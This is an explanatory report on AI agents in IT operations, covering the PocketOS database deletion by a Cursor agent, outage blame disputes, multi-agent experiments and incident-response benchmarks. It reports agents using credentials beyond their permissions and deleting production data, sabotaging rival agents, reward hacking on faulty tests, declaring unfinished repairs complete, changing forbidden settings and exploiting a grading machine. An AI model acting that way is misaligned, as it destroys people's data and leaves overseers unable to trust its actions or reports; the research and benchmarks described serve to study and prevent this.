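Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and also delays deleting the backups. The change appears to have lasted, since Railway's support bot told a customer in August that nobody could shorten the wait to delete a volume (forum thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). At PocketOS, Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have left time to cancel the deletion.

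The delay doesn't help if an agent with the database password empties the tables and leaves the volume in place. Whether anyone can undo that depends on the database. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents built on small models access to practice databases and tasks that contained hazards. Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and none of the 432 trials on it ended in a permanent loss of protected data. On MySQL and SQLite, 15% of trials did, though the researchers had cleared the log that MySQL normally keeps. Across all the databases, the agents lost only a backup copy in more than half of the trials with a loss.

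In a separate test without a model, the researchers ran scripted mistakes against four databases. The vendors' minimum recommended backups undid every loss of protected rows. PocketOS could have taken this ordinary precaution by keeping a daily copy with another provider, under a credential that wasn't on the developers' machines. It would then have lost at most a day of bookings and wouldn't have had to wait for Railway.

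Kaya and colleagues point to two similar cases. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, and the platform's rollback restored it. In February 2026, an agent working for the training company DataTalks.Club deleted a production database and its automatic snapshots. AWS support restored the data a day later from an internal snapshot. In both cases, as at PocketOS, the agent couldn't reach the copy that survived. An undo tool that the agent controls offers less protection, as the limits of undo in STRATUS suggested.

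### An ordinary access error?

Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the same outage is almost certainly true, but it is about what can happen and leaves open how often it does. The number of destructive mistakes that take effect can be written as

N × p × q

where N is the number of actions, p is the chance that an action is a destructive mistake, and q is the chance that the controls let such a mistake through. Misconfigured access raises q for people and agents alike. Agents could make matters worse by raising N or p.

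AI agents can cause more outages than people even if they are no more careless. Suppose one change in 10,000 is a destructive mistake that gets through. An engineer who makes 10 changes a week would cause one about every 19 years. If an agent makes 200 changes a week for the same engineer, it would cause about one a year. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. If that means mistakes per change, there could still be many more outages in total. Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), so the number of changes made with it has probably grown.

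The two Railway deletions provide evidence about p. The customer meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas Cursor introduced a deletion that its task didn't call for, then searched for a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose. Lax access explains why both requests succeeded, but not why Cursor made one. Abdelwahab argues that agents, unlike people, work from an interpretation of the task that can drift, and often have no information that a business depends on the volume they are deleting. Railway has an interest in that argument because it shifts some of the blame to the agent.

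There is some independent support for it. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's own warning that Claude Opus 4.6, the model Cursor was running, had shown "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal pilot use. Kaya and colleagues saw something similar in trials where they gave agents limited permissions but left an administrator's credential in a table. Two small models used the credential, mostly after the database had refused a request. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it found the credential, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. These models are far weaker than Opus, and such cases made up only 24 of 4,032 trials, but the sequence resembles the one at PocketOS, where the agent met an obstacle and then used a credential to do something its own permissions wouldn't have allowed.

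Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence, though it supports both sides. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the cause named in the report. In their version of the Replit case, the project's tests ran on the production database, while in the control they ran on a temporary one. Agents built on five current models wiped the production data in about half of the runs that used the production database and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all the incidents, the models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, but in at most 1% of control runs.

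Removing the hazard prevents nearly all the harm, as Amazon's emphasis on access would suggest, but current models still often make the mistake when the hazard is present. These rates don't apply to everyday work, because every replication puts the agent in a situation that has already led to an incident. The researchers also didn't test engineers in the same situations, so the results can't show whether agents make these mistakes more often than people do. Testing engineers too would do much to settle the dispute.

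Wang and colleagues also tried warning the agents after each tool output. Warnings that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the rate of harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Notes of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left the rate between 83% and 98%. This suggests that the models often cause harm because they haven't detected the danger, and that general instructions to be careful do little. Such warnings are of limited use to an operator, who would need to know about the hazard to write them and could then often remove the hazard instead.

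The API set the pace of the PocketOS deletion, so a script or a person issuing the same command would have deleted the volume just as quickly, and speed matters less than the headlines imply. An agent does shorten the time between meeting a problem and acting on it. An engineer who has to hunt for a token and look up a deletion command has several chances to reconsider or ask a colleague. Nobody watching Cursor could have stepped in within nine seconds, so safeguards had to either prevent the deletion or make it reversible.

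### Who gets the blame

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and says little about his own company's decision to keep a powerful token where an agent could read it. Railway accepts that its interface was unsafe but stresses that the customer's token had maximum access. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Amazon blames an engineer's access, and Quinn objects that the company is protecting the reputation of its AI tools at the expense of its staff.

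*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, attributes such failures to the whole system, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority. That explanation fits both cases better than blaming a single culprit. It could also let everyone involved avoid responsibility, so it helps to ask who could have changed each part. PocketOS could have moved the token and kept a separate backup, Railway could have delayed the deletion, and Cursor could have blocked a destructive request to a hosting provider. Any one of these measures would have prevented most of the harm.

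The same dispute can arise when an AI tool only gives advice. In March 2026, Amazon disputed another Financial Times story, this one about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again said that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. Fortune (2026) notes press reports that internal documents had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about them.

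Companies may not discover dangerous access until something goes wrong, because most of what agents do with it is harmless. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approval prompts for their coding agents and kept production credentials in the same environment. Two of the agents each deleted a temporary table on a production system. The deletions were authorised and no production data was lost, so the company didn't treat either as a security incident. With a different task, the same setup could have destroyed customer data. A team could find such cases early by searching its logs for every deletion an agent has made in production and asking what would have stopped each one if the target had been wrong.

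## Experiments that compare one agent with several

The Cost Explorer and PocketOS failures each involved one agent, so they don't show whether a second agent would have objected or made the same guess. In several experiments, researchers gave the same task to one agent and to a group. The groups usually did better, but they usually also had better instructions, more evidence or more computing time.

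### One prompt or three

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) used a single simulated incident. A team has released version 2.4.0 of a login service, 45% of requests fail, and the service's database connections are at 85% of capacity. The right answer is to roll back to version 2.3.0 and check the connection settings.

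In one condition, TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, received one prompt that asked for the cause, a repair plan and the risks. In a second, the same model received three prompts in sequence. The first asked for the cause, the second included that answer and asked for a repair, and the third included the repair and asked for its risks. Ordinary code then combined the answers. Both of these conditions ran 116 times. A third condition represented an engineer reading dashboards, but its times were simulated and it proposed no actions.

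Drammeh scored each answer automatically:

Quality = 0.4V + 0.3S + 0.3R

V is the share of proposed actions that are technically possible. S measures how specific the actions are, with full marks for an exact version number or command. R measures how many words the actions share with the right answer. Any score above 0.5 counts as "actionable".

| Measure | One call | Three calls |
|---|---|---|
| Possible (V) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
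| Specific (S) | 0.007 | 0.557 |
| Matches the right answer (R) | 0.003 | 0.417 |
| Overall quality | 0.403 | 0.692 |
| Actionable answers | 2 of 115 | 116 of 116 |
| Average time | 41.6 seconds | 40.3 seconds |

The single-call column leaves out one trial that took 67 minutes. The single call got nearly all its points from V, because advice such as "investigate recent changes" is always possible.

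Drammeh's experiment mainly tests splitting a prompt. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as several model instances with separate conversations, coordinated through code, and Drammeh's three calls just about meet that definition. But none of the calls could use a tool, look anything up or decide what to do next, and all three used the same model and the same incident. A very small model may well handle three short questions better than one long one, but that doesn't show that an operations team needs three agents.

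The prompts also differed in content. As printed, the second of the three prompts includes a request for version numbers, and the third lists 2.3.0 as the last stable version. The single prompt includes neither, but answers that name 2.3.0 score higher. A fairer test would include the same facts and requests in the single prompt.

Every three-call trial received the same score, probably because the system gave almost the same answer each time. In the paper's sample answer, the first action names a version and a command (1 point for specificity), the second names the database (0.67), and the third only says to monitor error rates (0). The average is 0.557, exactly the mean over all 116 trials. Drammeh presents the identical scores as a reason to trust the method in production, but every trial used the same incident, so the results don't show how the system would handle a different one. Drammeh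 acknowledges the single scenario and expects the gap in quality to narrow with larger models.

### CORTEX and security alerts

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compared tool-using agents on deciding whether a security alert needs action, using investigations from companies' security teams. In the multi-agent system, an orchestrator runs the process, and a behaviour-analysis agent sends each alert to one or more of seven specialists. Each specialist gathers evidence for one kind of alert. The specialist for impossible travel, for example, checks whether one account logged in from two places over 500 miles apart in less time than the journey would take. A reasoning agent then combines the findings into a report.

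One of the two single-agent baselines was given only the alert. The other could call the same tools as CORTEX, with the same limits on calls and turns.

| | Alert only | One agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, alerts that need action | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| F1, alerts that don't | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| False-positive rate | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Tool calls per alert | 0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
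| Tokens per alert | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |
| Median time | 28 seconds | 44.6 seconds | 152.4 seconds |

CORTEX was clearly more accurate than the single agent with tools, but it used 5.7 times as many tokens and took 3.4 times as long. It is less clear which errors it avoided, because a false positive is normally a harmless alert that a system flags, but Wei and colleagues write that they computed the false positive rate on wrong predictions of "non-actionable", which would be missed threats.

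The single agent also made fewer look-ups than CORTEX, although it was allowed the same number. Some of CORTEX's advantage may therefore come from its specialists' fixed checks, which make it gather more evidence. Wei and colleagues didn't test how a single agent would perform if it had to run the same checks, or if it could use 23,600 tokens.

CORTEX treats an alert as needing action if any specialist recommends escalating it, whatever the others found. Suppose three specialists each wrongly flag 5% of harmless alerts, independently of one another. CORTEX's rule would then escalate about 14% of harmless alerts, while a majority vote would escalate less than 1%. Now suppose an attack leaves traces that only one specialist can see, and that specialist detects it 90% of the time. The rule would catch at least 90% of such attacks, but a majority vote would catch only about 9%, because a second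 specialist would have to flag the same alert by mistake. The rule therefore suits agents that look at different evidence, because being outnumbered is then only weak evidence that an agent is wrong.

### What changes in an outage

CORTEX returns a verdict on a finished record, and looking up a user's history doesn't change what the user did. Zhao and colleagues argue that an outage must be investigated over time, partly because each action changes both the service and the evidence for the next decision. For example, restarting the payment servers temporarily removes the memory growth that pointed to the cache.

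The escalation rule would also work badly. In the payment incident, the checkout agent sees timeouts, the payments agent sees memory growth, and the database agent may see extra queries from the retries. All three have good reason for concern, so the rule would page all three teams. Everyone already knows something is wrong, but the agents have to work out which problem caused the others.

Delay also does more harm when a service is failing. CORTEX took 108 seconds longer than the single agent, which hardly matters for an alert that would otherwise wait in a queue. If 200 payments are failing each minute, the same delay means about 360 more failed payments, unless someone applies a quick remedy while the agents investigate.

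### Written procedures or more agents

In *Flow-of-Action*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a group of agents on 90 service faults of nine types, such as packet loss and memory pressure, which they injected into a practice online shop. A main agent makes the decisions. Helper agents propose next steps, interpret observations, write code and judge whether the main agent has found the cause.

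The system also has written procedures, like runbooks. It finds the procedure that best matches the fault, turns the steps into a program and runs the whole program at once. Pei and colleagues do this because the latest result tends to distract a model that follows steps one by one. If no procedure matches, a model drafts a new one.

With GPT-4 Turbo, Flow-of-Action averaged 64.01% across two measures, against 35.50% for ReAct, a single agent that chooses its own steps. Flow-of-Action scored 70.89% for locating the fault and 57.12% for naming its type, while ReAct scored 47.67% and 23.33%. In one place, the paper mislabels the averages as localization accuracy.

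The researchers then removed parts of the system, using the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 54.06% |
| Without the agent that judges whether the cause is known | 35.00% |
| Without the agent that interprets observations | 34.39% |
| Without the agent that proposes steps | 33.67% |
| Without instructions for using the procedures | 27.50% |
| Without the procedures | 15.39% |
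| ReAct, a single agent | 19.17% |

Without procedures, the group scored lower than the single agent, but with them it scored higher on GPT-3.5 than ReAct did on GPT-4. The procedures therefore seem to matter more than the number of agents or the strength of the model. Removing any one of the three helpers in the table also lowered the score by about 20 points. Pei and colleagues didn't give the procedures to a single agent, so their results don't show how much the group adds once the instructions are good.

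Data preparation can matter as much as procedures. In *OpsAgent* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), three agents on the same 14-billion-parameter model work out when a fault began, what type it is and where it is, then criticise one another's reasoning. OpsAgent fully solved 16.5% of its test incidents, while single-agent methods on the same model solved 0.8% to 2.3%. OpsAgent's result fell to 2.3% without the software that turns raw telemetry into short descriptions, to 6.8% without the mutual criticism, and to 8.3% without training on other incidents from the same systems.

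Lenovo ran OpsAgent on 10,492 production incidents over 53 days, and engineers confirmed 84% of its diagnoses. It correctly diagnosed 97% of routine incidents and 54% of the harder ones. Lenovo didn't run a one-agent system on the same incidents, so the deployment can't show whether it needed three agents.

### Information lost between agents

Groups of agents also fail in ways that a single agent can't. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 1,600 runs from seven general-purpose frameworks, none of them built for IT operations. They sorted the failures into 14 types within three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reports that among 1,642 of these runs, 58.1% had design problems, 53.3% had misalignment and 55.2% had checking problems.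 Many runs had more than one of these problems.

The same paper estimates the loss at each handover, when one agent briefs another. Its figures imply that 2.3% to 5.6% of briefings go wrong, depending on which failures count. If these failures are independent, an investigation with ten handovers has a 21% to 44% chance of at least one failed briefing.

An agent can also have the decisive fact and fail to convey it to the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that every agent had favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were spread among them. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts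 was right nearly every time. The same failure could occur in the payment incident if every agent has information about the slow checkout but only one has information about the new release.

According to *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026), some guidance recommends that agents return short summaries to the lead agent, while one practitioner recommends that they share their full working. Summaries keep the lead agent's context small, but a specialist that sees two conflicting measurements may report only one, so the lead agent can't detect the conflict. A specialist could instead return a short summary with a separate list of the evidence against it.

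### Agreement based on a shared error

Agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named a code branch "mvp-game-loop". If agents give the same diagnosis because they share a model, a vote such as Triangle's can look more certain than it is.

An illustrative calculation shows by how much. Three agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the newest release caused the slowdown, and each is wrong 20% of the time. In a share c of incidents, the same misleading evidence affects all three, so they are all right or all wrong together. In the remaining incidents they err independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then c, and the chance that the majority is wrong is

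0.2c + 0.104(1 − c)

because independent agents produce a wrong majority 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³).

| Correlation | Majority is wrong | All three agree | Wrong when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 52% | 1.5% |
| 0.39 | 14.1% | 71% | 11.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The middle row uses the correlation that Kohli measured among nine models. The vote still improves on one agent's 20% error rate, but by over a third less than if the agents were independent. Correlation reduces the reliability of unanimous diagnoses even more. An engineer who trusts one would be wrong about one time in nine, compared with one in 65 if the agents were independent. Correlated agents also agree more often, so the engineer has no visible warning that their agreement is less informative.

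Discussion between agents can remove useful disagreement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Recording each agent's answer before the discussion would at least preserve such views. In another case from the same experiment, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. An incident system could fail the same way if a repair agent treated another agent's guess that "the cache is probably full" as a measurement.

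Agents with conflicting goals can sabotage one another. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same server program, each in a different language, without telling them about the others. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but some older models mostly settled the conflict by force or failed to settle it. Two repair agents with opposite ideas about checkout's retries could clash in a similar way, which is a good reason for STRATUS's rule that only one agent may write at a time.

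### How cheating spreads

A wrong result does more damage when other agents copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, using programming problems, with 20,111 agent sessions and six commercial models. In each problem, one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

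When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared file that listed teammates' code from the previous round, labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third had already cheated in the first round, when the file was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When it was withheld from agents in teams, 4 of 68 cheated.

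An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the code still cheated. Agents may take the file as a sign that cheating is tolerated, but they can also imitate its working code, which stays in the file after a cheat is rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. One planted agent cheated every time. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

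Warnings from honest agents worked best before the cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, after a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted". Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most sessions used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid notes that another study ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's models the other way round.

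These were programming puzzles with a deliberate flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages don't carry over to incident response. But the same mechanism could operate there. For example, an agent could end an alert by raising its threshold, and the ticket system could mark the incident as resolved because the alert stopped. Later agents that search old tickets would then find an accepted method for ending that alert. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. For the payment service, the check before closing an incident could measure completed payments, which changing the threshold doesn't affect.

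### When separate agents are worth having

A single agent is a sensible starting point. In its January guide, Anthropic says that one agent handles most business workflows well, and in October it advised developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality while cutting cost and delay. Zhao and colleagues give four reasons for separating agents: different data, tools, permissions or checking duties. These reasons fit the experiments well, though each has limits.

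Dividing work among agents by data source makes sense when one source would overwhelm the others. *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for telecom faults in which three agents separately handle old tickets, system logs and technical documents. The log agent reduces hundreds of thousands of lines to a few findings, each tied to an exact quotation, so the main agent can check the findings without reading the full logs. On 987 real tickets, 59.9% of the reports identified at least the right family of components. That figure doesn't show how well one agent would have done with the same filtered logs.

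Giving each set of tools its own agent can make sense when each set needs its own instructions to be used well, as with CORTEX's specialists. If one agent can use all the tools reliably, dividing them among several agents only adds handovers.

Separate permissions can be worthwhile even if they don't improve the diagnosis. If the repair agent receives only a structured request, such as "roll back payments by one version", hostile text in a log or ticket never enters the context of the agent that can change production. The policy gateway still has to check the request, since the diagnosis may be wrong.

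A checking agent adds most when it gathers its own evidence. If it reads only the investigator's summary, it will probably repeat the investigator's mistakes, for the reasons in the calculation above. For the payment incident, a reasonable system might have one read-only investigator with access to all the telemetry and runbooks, a repair agent that can only request a rollback, and a checker that measures completed payments directly. The checker could be ordinary code. Before adding a second investigator, a team should test whether the first one does as well alone with the same runbooks and twice the token budget.

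## Tests of agents on live practice systems

Researchers build practice systems that teams can break without harming customers. A team needs such a system to compare one investigating agent with two, or to decide whether an agent may restart servers. In tests published in 2026, the best agents handled about three in five failures that occurred one at a time, but agents repaired almost nothing when dozens of failures overlapped.

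### How a live test works

To turn the payment incident into a test, researchers would install a practice online shop on Kubernetes and run a program that keeps placing orders. They would record how the healthy shop behaves, deploy the payment version with the unlimited cache, and wait for latency to rise. They would then give the agent a time limit and tools for reading telemetry and changing the system. Once the agent reported that the repair was finished, a separate program would check whether payments were going through again.

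The score depends heavily on that last check. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares the checks in earlier suites. In AIOpsLab (48 problems), a repair passes if every service is up afterwards, and in ITBench (42 scenarios for reliability engineers), it passes when the alert clears. Restarting the payment servers could pass either check, even though the cache would still have no limit.

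Clark and colleagues, who built SREGym, point out other weaknesses. In both earlier suites, the software that injects the fault runs where an agent can find it and switch it off. Some tests inject only a symptom, such as dropped network packets, so there is no defect to repair and the only remedy is to stop the injector. AIOpsLab scores detection, localization, diagnosis and mitigation as separate problems, although in a real incident a mistake in one affects the next.

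Three newer tests each address a different part of this. SREGym hides the fault injector and adds faults in hardware and operating systems. Incident-Arena checks whether a repair lasts. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps one system running while new faults arrive.

| | SREGym | Incident-Arena | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 90 problems, one at a time | 20 tasks, one at a time | About 60 overlapping faults in each run |
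| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Full success | Correct diagnosis and a recovered service | Recovery under traffic, with a lasting repair that stays within the task's limits | Alerts grouped, cause located and fault repaired in time |
| Best result | 60.7% | 60% to 65% | 41.3 points out of 100 |

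### Faults that agents rarely consider

An agent in SREGym submits a written diagnosis and then repairs the system. A language model grades the diagnosis using nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent found the right component, described the fault correctly and blamed neither too much nor too little. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. The model's grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Ordinary code checks the repair.

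Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed 72.6% of failures correctly and repaired slightly more, but it did both in only 60.7% of runs. When its diagnosis was wrong, it still repaired the failure 54% of the time. Agents sometimes recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, or kept trying after a first attempt failed. Engineers do much the same when they reverse a recent release. Customers benefit from such repairs even when the agent's explanation is wrong.

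Most SREGym problems resemble those in the older suites. On the 13 that don't, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right 28.2% of the time, compared with 60.8% on problems taken directly from AIOpsLab and ITBench. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figures were 15.4% and 57.8%. In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally returns read errors. The agents didn't find the cause in any of nine runs. They blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's error handling, and never suggested examining the disk.

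Other new problems involve metastable failures, which sustain themselves after the trigger has gone. For one problem, Clark and colleagues gave a hotel-booking application a 50-millisecond timeout and up to 30 retries, sent it heavy traffic, and then briefly overloaded its processors. The requests timed out and retried together, which kept the application overloaded after the processors recovered. The retries in the payment incident could have the same effect. Each of these problems combines a faulty setting with a limit on resources, and no agent identified how the two interact.

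### A network rule that did not exist

In one failed run, an agent reached a wrong diagnosis from accurate data. The researchers had set Go programs to run garbage collection far too often in an environment with little spare computing capacity, which slowed every service there.

The agent found a gap of about 300 milliseconds in the request traces for calls from the front end to a service that supplies hotel profiles. The profile service's own code finished in microseconds, so the agent concluded that the network was slow. It submitted a diagnosis that a rule on the profile service's network connection was delaying traffic by about 150 milliseconds in each direction. Those delays would add up to the gap, but no such rule existed.

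The agent then proposed repairs aimed at the imaginary rule. It never inspected the memory setting, and it never restarted the services, which would have helped break the cycle. Listing the network rules would have disproved its diagnosis. Comparing the service with others would have too, because a rule on one service's connection couldn't explain why they were all slow.

The guess is also strange for a production system, where engineers rarely find a rule that adds a fixed delay to one service. Testers often create such rules to simulate a slow network, so the agent may have been guessing what a tester would do. Zhao and colleagues warn that agents may recognise the conventions of a benchmark, and such knowledge would be useless or harmful in a real outage.

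Clark and colleagues found that agents usually settle on the first plausible anomaly. In one problem, a service crashed because someone had changed the password of the database it used. Agents could see that a basic connection to the database worked but the login failed. One agent mentioned the password-setting command several times but still blamed a shortage of memory. When the researchers added minor, unrelated disturbances, every agent made fewer correct diagnoses, with Claude Code's rate falling to 62.6%.

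### Repairs that have to last

Incident-Arena tests whether a repair holds. Of its 20 tasks, 13 use a Slack-like messaging application that its creators built, although they describe the tasks as grounded in real open-source software. Six use Frappe's business software and one uses Saleor, an online-shop system. Each agent has an hour. The average trial took 68 steps and 4.0 million tokens.

A repair must pass two gates. The outcome gate measures errors, latency and completed work under fresh traffic for three minutes after the agent has stopped. The safety gate restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger to test whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact. Both gates are ordinary code, so the agent can't pass by writing a persuasive report.

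GPT-6 Astra did best, though Fu and colleagues give its top score as 64.3%, 65% and 60.0% in different places. The 60.0% figure is 36 passes in 60 trials. Leaving out four trials may explain part of the discrepancy, since 36 passes in 56 would be 64.3%. Averaged over all settings for how long the model reasons, Astra passed 59% of trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. With only 20 tasks, Astra's true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 74%, so its lead over Opus may be due to chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

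The overall scores also don't show how much the agents differ on individual tasks. On one task with faulty database permissions and a faulty queue, Astra passed every trial and Opus 5.5 failed every one. On another, where messages slow down and then storage slows down, Opus passed 87% of trials and Astra passed none. A company choosing between them would learn more from testing both on its own common incidents than from the overall scores. An agent that acts alone also needs to be consistent, and Astra's chance of passing the same task three times in a row averaged 41%.

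More reasoning helped only a little. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost of a trial more than doubled.

### False repairs and harmful changes

Across the 3,000 Incident-Arena trials, 1,139 passed both gates, while 990 restored service but failed the safety gate. Checking only for recovery would have given a success rate of 71% instead of 38%. Some counts in the paper's text and tables disagree, but the differences are far too small to explain that gap.

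Agents often declared success too early. In tasks with several faults, they made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials and declared 549 of those repairs complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. Even agents that made every change in the reference solution failed 41% of the time. Some stopped while a backlog was still draining. Others also made a harmful change, such as raising the number of database connections from the correct value to one above a safe limit.

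In 448 failed trials, an agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change, usually in a part of the system unrelated to the fault. In an earlier version of the test, Claude Opus 5 used a flaw in the test environment to run its own code on the machine that graded it, instead of finishing the repair. The researchers had left out information it needed to submit its work, which may help to explain the attack but wouldn't reassure the owner of a production system.

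Fu and colleagues also tested how easily a brief recovery could mislead an agent. In a modified task, an outside process reintroduced the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after its test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. A second check a minute later would probably have caught most of these mistakes.

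Fu and colleagues report that in a test called R2Act, agents chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. In DBA-Bench, which uses live databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. Few tests include people, so it's usually impossible to tell whether an agent's success rate would be acceptable in an engineer.

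### Sixty faults in an hour

SRE-Marathon resembles an unusually difficult shift for an operations team. Tian and colleagues inject about 60 faults into a practice application over an hour, with about six active at a time, then monitor the application for another half hour. Some faults are code or configuration changes that look reasonable and pass the usual tests, so rolling back a release can be the right repair.

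The agent runs every two minutes and receives its own notes and every alert so far. Nobody tells it that an incident has begun or which alerts belong together. If checkout and payments both raise alerts, the agent has to decide whether there is one incident or two.

The scoring rewards progress in order:

Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × average of (a + ab + abc)/3

For each fault, a is 1 if the agent linked at least one of its alerts to a matching incident, b is 1 if it named the exact service and faulty item, and c is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Otherwise each is 0. If the agent attempted a forbidden operation during the run, such as reading a protected secret, d is 1, which halves the score. An agent that groups alerts perfectly and does nothing else gets 33 points.

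Keep-agent scored highest, at 41.3. It groups most of the alerts with fixed rules and, each time it wakes, calls Kimi K2.5 once to propose causes and repairs. A scripted runbook that used no language model came second, at 33.5, and Claude Code and Codex scored between 8 and 21. No system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, which it did three times.

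These results probably understate what current agents can do, because Tian and colleagues tested only two cheaper models. Each fault also disappears after 4 to 12 minutes, which gives the agent only a few chances to repair it. One agent, ReAct, repaired half of the faults when it faced five that lasted until the end of the run. It repaired 18% when it faced ten, and 0.6% in the full test. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline.

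Identifying the faulty service often wasn't enough to repair it. In one run, a deployment pointed to a bad version of a program and needed to be rolled back. Claude Code identified the service but first tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the safety software rejected. It requested the rollback two minutes before the fault was due to disappear, too late for the repair to count. In a run on another application, Keep-agent rolled back a deployment with the same kind of fault within three minutes.

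The agents also made many changes to the wrong services. Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 made 69 changes, and 46% of them affected no service with an active fault. ReAct with GPT-5.6 Luna made 35% of its changes outside the services that its chosen incident could affect.

Tian and colleagues also estimated the harm to users by comparing the number of failed or very slow requests with the number in a run without an agent. With Kimi K2.5, five of nine agents left users worse off, by up to 50%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, by less than 1%. The comparison is noisy. One agent that changed nothing appeared to reduce the harm by 7%, and another appeared to increase it by 24% with only five changes in three runs. The 50% increase is less likely to be due to chance.

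### The right service for the wrong reason

In another group of tests, agents receive recorded telemetry and only have to diagnose the failure. OpenRCA contains 335 recorded failures from three systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of data. The agent may have to name the time, component and reason for a failure, and it gets no credit if any requested part is wrong. As *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) explains, the reasons come from a fixed vocabulary, and the time counts as correct if it falls within a set tolerance.

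When OpenRCA appeared in 2025, the best model solved 11.34% of the cases. LLM Stats' leaderboard page, *OpenRCA*, lists only Claude Opus 4.6, with a score of 34.9%, so it can't show how well the newest models do.

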